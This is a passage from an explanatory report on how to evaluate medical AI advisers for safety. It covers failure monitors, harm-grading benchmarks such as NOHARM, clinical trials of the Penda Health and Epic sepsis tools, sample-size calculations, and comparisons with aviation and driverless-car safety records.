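With a reliable measure of uncertainty, the adviser can abstain when the range is too wide. Suppose it makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases. If it abstains in the 200 most uncertain cases, and those contain 25 of the errors, the error rate among the other 800 falls from 4% to 1.9%. The developer then has to report both the error rate and the share of cases without advice, because the system could look safer by answering only the easy cases. The study also has to follow the 200 patients who got no advice, since they still need a dose.

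The uncertainty measure itself needs testing on difficult inputs. In Subramanian's walking study, a common dropout-based uncertainty measure fell while forecast error more than tripled.

### Comparing the forecast with what happened

A monitor can check whether a model's forecasts are coming true instead of relying on the model's confidence. If the adviser forecast pressures of 65, 68 and 71 but the patient's readings are 64, 62 and 59, something is wrong, even if the monitor can't identify the cause.

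Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a monitor of this kind for a surgical robot. They trained a world model only on successful demonstrations to predict the range of images that could normally follow from the recent camera images and the next four commanded movements. The monitor scores how unusual the real image is within that range. For each task, the researchers set the alarm threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. This is conformal prediction applied to whole runs. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those 19, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is at most one in 20.

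The recordings used to test the monitor covered four tasks, two in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two on a physical robot with synthetic tissue. They included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The table compares different ways of scoring the same images with the same world model.

| Score and camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the image is, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
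| How unusual the image is, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Distance from a single forecast, wrist camera | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| The model's own uncertainty, wrist camera | 4.1% | 0% |

The last row matters most for safety claims. A model's uncertainty describes only its forecast, so the model can be confident about what should happen next even when the needle has already fallen. Measuring the distance from a single forecast also worked badly, perhaps because it penalises harmless variation as well as real failures.

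The camera's position affected the results almost as much as the score did. With the fixed camera, the same method missed more than half of the failures, probably because most of them happened at the tip of the instrument. A hospital with a different camera arrangement couldn't assume that the 95.6% result would hold.

Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by moving the tissue or freezing the camera. The wrist monitor detected 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. The second figure is the better guide to ordinary use. The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the threshold comes only from successful runs.

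On average, alarms came 0.98 seconds after a failure began. They were almost immediate when simulated blood covered the lens, but took 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position. Whether a one-second delay is short enough depends on what the instrument is touching. The monitor only raises an alarm, so a person or another system has to make the robot safe.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a system that rarely fails. If one run in 100 failed, 1,000 runs would produce about ten true alarms and 25 false ones at these rates. Staff might learn to ignore the alarms.

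Ordinary robots do not always recover from the failures they detect. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a monitor on a real packing task detected 15 of 18 failures (83%), and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15, or 72% of all failures. A safety claim based only on the detection rate would therefore overstate how often the robot recovered. No false alarm triggered a recovery.

For drugs, even a quick alarm may come too late, because nobody can take back a dose. *ReAP* (2026) describes a robot monitor that also assesses each proposed action before the robot carries it out. On three real tasks, including folding cloth and stacking plates, the system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) was 0.804. A similar check in medicine would depend on the same kind of forecast that the planner may have got wrong, so it would be most useful if it came from a separate model.

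### Grading harm, including harm from doing nothing

Once testers have found the errors, they need to decide how much each one matters. The best template for this is NOHARM, a benchmark for medical advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues presented it in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and have since revised and expanded it. NOHARM tests language models, but its grading method would work for any system that recommends actions.

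The 100 core cases come from questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. The researchers listed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. The adviser should recommend actions rated 7 or more, and leaving one out is an error of omission. It should not recommend actions rated 3 or less, and recommending one is an error of commission. The harm is mild for a rating of 3 or 7, moderate for 2 or 8, and severe for 1 or 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

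The main analysis covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An earlier version with 31 tools gave similar results. ICT&health reported that its highest rate of potential severe harm was 22.2% and that about three-quarters of errors were omissions.

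*IatroBench* (2026), a study with a preregistered analysis plan, supports the same conclusion. All six language models it tested scored higher on average for harm by omission than for harm by commission. A review that checks the advice only for dangerous statements would therefore miss most of the harm.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the real systems. An adviser that abstains can cause the same harm unless a doctor takes over. A vasopressor adviser that can't suggest fluids makes an error of omission whenever a patient needs them, even if all its doses are reasonable.

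The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not how often patients were injured. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. The cases were also outpatient questions, so they provide little evidence about intensive care.

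Error detection also depends on the grader. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). NOHARM's automated grader matched physicians' judgements about as well as the physicians matched each other, at about 0.8, but it had a different task. It only has to decide whether the advice contains an action on the list, because physicians have already graded the harm. Developers who want to automate part of a review should probably divide the work the same way.

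### Fewer errors, more serious harm

Suppose testers give the same 1,000 cases to a language model and to a world model. They put both sets of advice into the same format so reviewers can't tell which system produced each one. They also don't tell reviewers what happened to the patients, since knowing that a patient died could make a reasonable decision look reckless. The reviewers find errors in 40 of the language model's cases and 25 of the world model's.

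Because both systems had the same cases, the right comparison is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores the cases in which both systems were right or both were wrong, and asks whether the rest divide unevenly. If the two systems never erred on the same case, the test statistic is

(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. If the systems were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence for the world model is suggestive but weak. The overlap matters. If both systems had erred on the same 15 cases, the remaining errors would be 25 and 10, and the p-value would be about 0.01. A report that gives only the totals leaves out the information needed to judge them.

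Now suppose that 4 of the language model's errors are severe, compared with 10 of the world model's. The world model would then have done more serious harm despite making fewer errors. NOHARM combines the grades by giving a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. The table applies these weights to this example.

| | Language model | World model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 40 | 25 |
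| Severe errors | 4 | 10 |
| Weighted total if all other errors are mild | 132 | 255 |
| Weighted total if all other errors are moderate | 384 | 360 |

The world model looks almost twice as harmful if the other errors are mild, and slightly less harmful if they are moderate. Wu and colleagues chose their weights partly because those weights gave a stable ranking of systems, not because anyone had measured that a severe error is three times as bad as a moderate one. Developers should therefore publish the number of errors at each grade as well as the weighted total.

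The difference in severe errors could also be due to chance. With counts of 10 and 4, an exact McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.18. If the same rates continued over 3,000 cases, the counts would be 30 and 12, and the p-value would fall below 0.01. Severe errors are rare even in a fairly poor system, so a study large enough to compare all errors is often too small to compare severe ones.

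A hospital shouldn't wait for the larger study before examining the ten severe errors. Its testers can trace each one by substitution, as described above. If eight of the ten occurred because the adviser couldn't suggest fluids, better forecasts wouldn't have prevented those eight. The developer would have to add fluids to the list of actions, or exclude patients who might need them, and then test the new version on cases that weren't used in the repair.

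## Which clinical studies would show benefit or harm?

Reviewing a fixed set of cases can show how often a system's advice is wrong, but the advice affects patients only through what doctors do with it. To learn whether patients do better, researchers have to study the vasopressor adviser in working hospitals. They usually do this in stages, to find the worst faults while few patients are at risk.

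| Stage | Question it answers | What should stop progress | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running on live data | Are the forecasts right for this hospital's current patients? | Poor calibration, late or missing data, too many dangerous suggestions | What doctors would do with the advice |
| Small supervised use | Can doctors use the adviser safely in ordinary work? | Doctors accept dangerous doses, ignore good ones, or get the advice too late | Whether fewer patients die |
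| Randomised trial | Do patients do better than they would with the alternatives? | An independent safety board finds more harm in one group | Very rare harms, or the effect of later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Does the adviser still work as patients, staff and software change? | Hazards rise above a limit set in advance | Whether the adviser caused a change in outcomes, unless some wards go without it |

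In silent running, the adviser makes its hourly forecasts from live data, but nobody on the ward sees them. This exposes problems that may not show up in old records, such as laboratory results that arrive an hour late. But like a test on past records, it checks forecasts only for the doses doctors chose.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes, but it is not a world model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it independently in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021) and found an AUROC of 0.63. It missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. *Patient Versus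 Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the original at every site.

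False alarms remain a problem. At the University of Michigan, a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases would flag about 188 of every 1,000 visits. Only 25 of the flagged patients would develop sepsis, and another 16 patients would develop it without being flagged. The 60% figure is also generous, because the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model can't score these patients reliably, and they made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model catches about 42% of all cases.

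The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, which is a good reason to do a silent run at each new site.

That silent run has to come before doctors depend on the tool. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals were already using the alerts in patient care. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, the model can seem more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

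In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The study of the second version didn't measure whether it saves lives. A good AUROC can't show that it does, because a correct alert helps only if it leads a doctor to do something useful that she wouldn't otherwise have done.

### Small supervised use

DECIDE-AI is the reporting guideline for early studies with real users. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses mainly on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.

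Work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, is a good example of what this stage can find. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda developed it. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

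Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found changing it awkward. In another early design, dismissing a red alert started a new check, which could produce another red alert before the clinician had finished typing. Running the check silently would not have revealed either problem, because both depend on how clinicians work.

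A small study can easily miss harm. Penda's quality team audited 100 outputs from the first version and found none unsafe among the 99 it could assess. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits with the same version and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), including 37 that raised major concerns.

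If the true rate in the audit had been 7.8%, a sample of 99 would contain no harmful outputs only about once in 3,000 tries. The two teams probably used different thresholds for harm. If only major concerns count, the rate is 2.5%, and a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time. Whoever runs this stage for the vasopressor adviser should therefore define harm beforehand and have outsiders rate the outputs.

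### Why doctor and system need testing together

Automation bias means trusting a machine too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms, following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A doctor using the vasopressor adviser might give too high a dose because the adviser suggests it, or overlook internal bleeding because the adviser forecasts stable blood pressure.

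Wrong AI suggestions can make doctors much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Doctors might stop trusting a product that was wrong this often, so the drop may not be as large in hospitals.

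A hypothetical example shows why an AI's accuracy alone can't predict its benefit. Suppose doctors working without help choose the right dose in 80% of cases. Good advice from the AI raises this to 95%, and bad advice lowers it to 45%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, doctors using it choose the right dose in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of cases. If it is right only 70% of the time, they choose the right dose in 80% of cases, the same as without help.

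*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. An adviser that displays its rollouts has the same risk because a plausible forecast could persuade a doctor to accept a bad dose.

Doctors also reject good advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested clinicians on written kidney cases. Clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without a language model and 57.5% with one, while the model alone scored 77.1%. Anyone who tested only the model would have expected a gain of about 40 percentage points, but the clinicians gained about 20.

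Clinicians sometimes do better with a model's help, even when the model makes mistakes. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a language model for complex heart cases, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists using AMIE usually noticed the hallucinations and made fewer errors overall.

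Both problems appeared at Penda. Clinicians using the first version adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations at least in part, although follow-up found no resulting injuries. Yet they changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of all visits.

### What trials of clinical AI have found

Most randomised trials of clinical AI are too small to detect effects on survival. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found 41 trials published by October 2021, with a median of 294 participants. None of the trial reports met every item of CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting AI trials, and 38 of the 41 didn't analyse the AI's errors. Judging all the trials by this checklist is a little harsh, since it was only published in September 2020.

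Reporting has since improved unevenly. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after the checklist and found a median concordance of 90%, though many still left out the version of the algorithm. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 73 trials, nearly all of language models, with a median of only 100 participants. Only 23% of the reports fully covered the version and 36.5% fully covered errors, so readers of most reports can't be sure which system the researchers tested or how it failed.

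Much of the randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two such trials of GPT-4. In one, which involved 50 physicians, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other, which involved 92 physicians, they scored 6.5 percentage points higher on treatment decisions with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case.

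Penda's second version has had the largest tests in real clinics. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

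Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. The physicians also judged care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a larger reduction than the physicians' ratings showed.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. An expert panel decided which cases counted as treatment failures without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

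Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted and unadjusted results differ in direction, perhaps because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with AI, compared with 90 of 675 at another.

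Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. The panel also reviewed advice from 1,000 red alerts and rated 4.2% of it as somewhat or clearly unsafe. The whole trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Proponents of world models therefore have to show that a world-model adviser outperforms a language-model aid that improves notes and decisions but has no proven effect on patients' health. Improving only the notes would not yet demonstrate an advantage.

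### A trial with three arms

For the reasons given earlier, the vasopressor adviser should be compared with both usual care and a current language-model aid in a three-arm trial. The two AI aids should have the same screen layout, data and dose limits, so that the doctors' experience differs as little as possible.

"Usual care" now often includes AI. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites an American Medical Association figure that 81% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, though this includes software for notes and scheduling. Banning such tools in one arm would make the comparison artificial, so researchers should instead record which tools doctors in every arm use.

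Randomising individual patients is simple, but a doctor who sees good advice for one patient may apply it to a later patient in the control group. Penda's clinicians seem to have learned this way, as the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the field study. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised clinicians. In intensive care, several doctors look after the same patient in a day, so it makes more sense to randomise wards. Researchers should do this separately within each hospital to avoid the imbalance that complicated the Kenyan results.

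Deaths within 90 days should be an outcome because they matter most and leave little room for judgement. Researchers also need to record these:

- **Unsafe advice.** Independent doctors rate a random sample of suggestions without knowing which system made them. Both aids can run silently in the usual-care wards, so that reviewers can compare their suggestions for the same patients.
- **Overrides.** The number of rejected suggestions is hard to interpret without a judgement of who was right. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of the red alerts reviewed, and the panel thought that only 28% of all their responses to these alerts were justified.
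- **Abstentions.** Researchers count these for each aid and follow the patients concerned.
- **Workload.** If each hourly suggestion took two extra minutes, as the cases in the GPT-4 trial did, one patient would take up 48 more minutes of doctors' time a day.

The team should follow SPIRIT-AI, the guideline for AI trial protocols, publish the protocol before the trial starts, and report the results according to CONSORT-AI. An independent board should review the safety data early. In the Kenyan trial, the board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. For a powerful drug in very sick patients, the first review should come sooner.

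### How many patients?

Suppose 20% of patients die under usual care and the adviser lowers this to 18%. The 20% is lower than the death rate in septic shock and would fit a trial that also admits milder cases. Researchers typically want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of patients needed in each arm is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

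where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. With 0.20 and 0.18, this gives 7.84 × 0.3076 / 0.0004, or about 6,000 patients per arm.

Randomising wards raises the number, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits and so tend to have similar outcomes. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. With m patients per ward, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

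1 + (m − 1)ρ

For wards of 100 patients and a within-ward correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.99. Each arm then needs about 12,000 patients on 120 wards, so the three arms together need 36,000 patients on 360 wards. Adding wards increases statistical power more than adding the same number of patients to existing wards. With 200 patients per ward, each arm would need 90 wards but 18,000 patients.

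Proponents of world models care most about the comparison with the language-model aid, which could need four times as many patients as the comparison with usual care. If deaths fall to 19% with the language-model aid and 18% with the world-model aid, the trial has to detect a difference of one percentage point. That takes about 24,000 patients per arm, or 47,000 when wards are randomised.

The claim written out earlier requires only that dosing hazards be rarer, and deaths no more frequent, than in either comparison group. Hazards are easier to study because each patient contributes 24 hourly decisions. If they occur in 1.9% of decisions in one arm and 1% in another, about 2,800 independent decisions per arm would be enough. But decisions about the same patient are correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, the trial needs about 22,000 decisions from 900 patients per arm, before allowing for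 correlation within wards.

Showing that an AI system does not increase deaths still requires a large trial. If the true death rate is 20% in both arms, researchers need about 6,300 patients per arm to rule out an increase of two percentage points, or 12,500 per arm if they randomize wards instead of individual patients. Many doctors would consider two extra deaths per 100 patients far too wide a margin.

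The Kenyan trial may have missed a modest benefit because it was designed to detect a large one. Agweyu and colleagues planned for treatment failures to fall by half, from 2% to 1%. Their result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

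### After release

Even a large trial covers a limited period and group of hospitals, so monitoring has to continue afterwards. Monitoring results can be misleading, because doctors who act on a useful warning may prevent the event it predicted. If the adviser forecasts low blood pressure and the doctor raises the dose in time, the pressure stays normal and the forecast seems mistaken. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to account for clinicians' reactions when evaluating prediction models already in use.

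If a world model takes actions as input, staff can rerun its forecast with the dose the doctor gave and compare the result with the patient's measured blood pressure. They can't do this with a risk score that lacks such an input. The comparison tests the forecast but doesn't show whether the model's advice improved the patient's outcome. To find that out, hospitals would have to keep some randomly chosen wards without the model.

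### Are trials too slow?

Developers can object that a trial's results apply only to software that nobody uses any more. Agweyu and colleagues partly agree. They tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and call their result "a temporal benchmark" because newer models are likely to do better. Much stronger language models were available when they published in June 2026.

But enrolling their 9,691 patients took only 12 weeks. Most of the delay came from analysis and publication. The larger vasopressor trial would take longer, but perhaps not years. If each of the 360 wards admitted ten eligible patients a month, enrolment would take ten months.

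Hospitals also replace software more slowly than developers update it. More than 100 organisations were still using the first Epic model almost three years after its replacement came out. A trial of the first model would have stayed relevant to them for years.

Researchers can also accommodate updates with a platform trial, in which new versions join one continuing protocol as separate arms, old ones leave, and all share a usual-care arm. At 6,000 patients per arm, testing three versions in separate two-arm trials would take six arms and 36,000 patients, while a platform trial would take four arms and 24,000 patients. Researchers should compare each version only with usual-care patients enrolled in the same period, since other aspects of care also change over time.

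In a stepped roll-out, wards start using the adviser in random order until all of them have it. For example, ten of 40 wards might start every three months. This suits a hospital that has already decided to buy the system but can't install it everywhere at once. Because more wards use the adviser in later months, a simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading. If deaths fell in spring because there was less flu, the adviser would appear to have reduced them. The analysis therefore has to compare wards within the same month. The hospital also needs a rule for halting the roll-out if patients come to harm.

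The third remedy is for the developer, hospitals and researchers to agree in advance which updates need new evidence, whatever the law requires. They could test every new version on stored cases and in a short silent run. If the new version changed more than, say, 2% of suggested doses, it would return to supervised use. Adding a new kind of action, such as giving fluids, or a new objective for the planner would require another randomised comparison.

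The team should measure these changes against the version tested in the trial, not the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates that each changed 1% of doses would all pass, although together they could change almost 10%.

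## How do driving, aviation and robotics show that rare failures are rare?

Even the 36,000-patient vasopressor trial sketched above could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. Engineers who build cars and aircraft have the same problem with rare failures.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose each use of a system has the same small probability p of causing harm, and uses are independent. The probability of n uses without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

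(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result, called the rule of three, is that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

To show that a system harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, a developer therefore needs 30,000 uses without harm. If one harm occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs 47,000 uses. If staff notice only half of all harms, the developer needs 60,000 uses with no known harm.

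Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

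More precise claims need far more driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

These figures also hold only if the software and the driving conditions stay the same. After an update, the count starts again unless the developer can show that the change made nothing worse.

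### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter target. Under guidance for large aircraft, a failure that could destroy the plane should be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one test rig, or 34 years on 10,000 rigs.

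In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing can't feasibly establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. They also examined whether it would help to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test whether each version fails that rarely on its own. But they can't assume independence, and testing for it at such low rates takes as long as testing the whole system. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

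Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record says about the future. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50% on that evidence alone. More confidence requires other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini examined these sources and found none strong enough to support a figure like one in a billion. They argue that nobody can demonstrate such a figure, not that the software is unsafe.

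Aviation relies on several kinds of evidence instead. Engineers measure the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to test, and calculate which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. They add backups, preferably of a different design. For the most critical software, the industry standard DO-178C requires traceable requirements and very thorough tests, but assigns no probability of failure. Airlines and investigators then study incidents in service, including those in which nobody was hurt.

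This approach can fail when an assumption in the analysis is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds, but two crashes killed 346 people.

It is also hard to apply to a learned transition model, because nobody wrote a requirement for each of its millions of parameters. It works better for the simple parts around the model. For example, engineers could check a dose cap on the vasopressor adviser almost completely, even if they couldn't verify the forecasts behind the dose.

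### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the best evidence from public roads. By its own count, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would put the upper bound on its death rate at 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That death belongs in Waymo's record if researchers count all fatal crashes involving its cars, but not if they count only those its software helped to cause.

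Researchers therefore compare less severe crashes, which happen more often. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, counting crashes regardless of fault. They compared the rates with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
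| Intersection crashes in which an airbag opened | 91% | 76–98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39–99% |

The last interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

Much of the dispute is about the human benchmark. Police reports miss many crashes, so Waymo's researchers raise the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, a reported reduction of 80% would shrink to about 71%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used insurance claims to address part of this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers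 of the newest cars.

The reduction in injuries is too large for these objections to explain. But Waymo's staff did much of the analysis, and the data cover one company's cars in a few mostly sunny cities. Waymo opened motorway trips to the public only in November 2025, so the older figures provide almost no evidence about safety at high speeds.

A good average can also hide a fault in an unusual situation. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases, some of them after an update meant to fix the problem. None of these cases injured anyone, so they wouldn't appear in a count of injury crashes. In January 2026 federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

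Cruise, a former rival, had a more serious failure in October 2023. Another driver's car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles by then, but those miles provided little evidence of how the cars would behave after such a collision.

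### Which component earned the record?

None of this is yet evidence for world models. The crash figures describe a whole service, including lidar, radar, cameras, detailed maps, remote staff and the choice of which streets to drive on. Waymo's driving software forecasts how other road users will move, which resembles a level 1 world model, but the crash comparison can't show how much those forecasts contribute because it doesn't include the same car without them.

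Waymo's World Model is a simulator that generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes the cars rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo announced it in February 2026 and built it on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The crash data that Kusano and colleagues analysed end in January 2025, so this simulator can't explain them.

Wayve, a British company, makes a similar division. Its GAIA models generate driving video for training and testing, while a separate network drives the car. A good safety record for Wayve's cars would therefore be only indirect evidence about GAIA.

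### Learned simulators as test tracks

A simulator can present a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. Its results are useful as safety evidence only if they match reality, so its developers have to run the same tests in the simulator and in the real world and compare the results.

NVIDIA and its partners have built three related simulators for surgical robots that generate video in response to a robot's movements. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which simulates a research version of the da Vinci robot. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to nine types of robot. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) presents a version fast enough for a person to control live. The table compares the evidence for these simulators with what Waymo and Wayve published about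 theirs.

| Simulator | Did developers compare simulated and real task results? | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Not in the announcement | None given | None given |
| Wayve's GAIA-2 | No, they measured video quality and control over the scene | None | None |
| Cosmos-Surg-dVRK | Yes | Six robot policies on four suturing tasks | Correlation 0.76; success overestimated by 15 percentage points |
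| Open-H simulator | No, they compared video frames | Up to 150 rollouts from 25 datasets | Pixel measures only |
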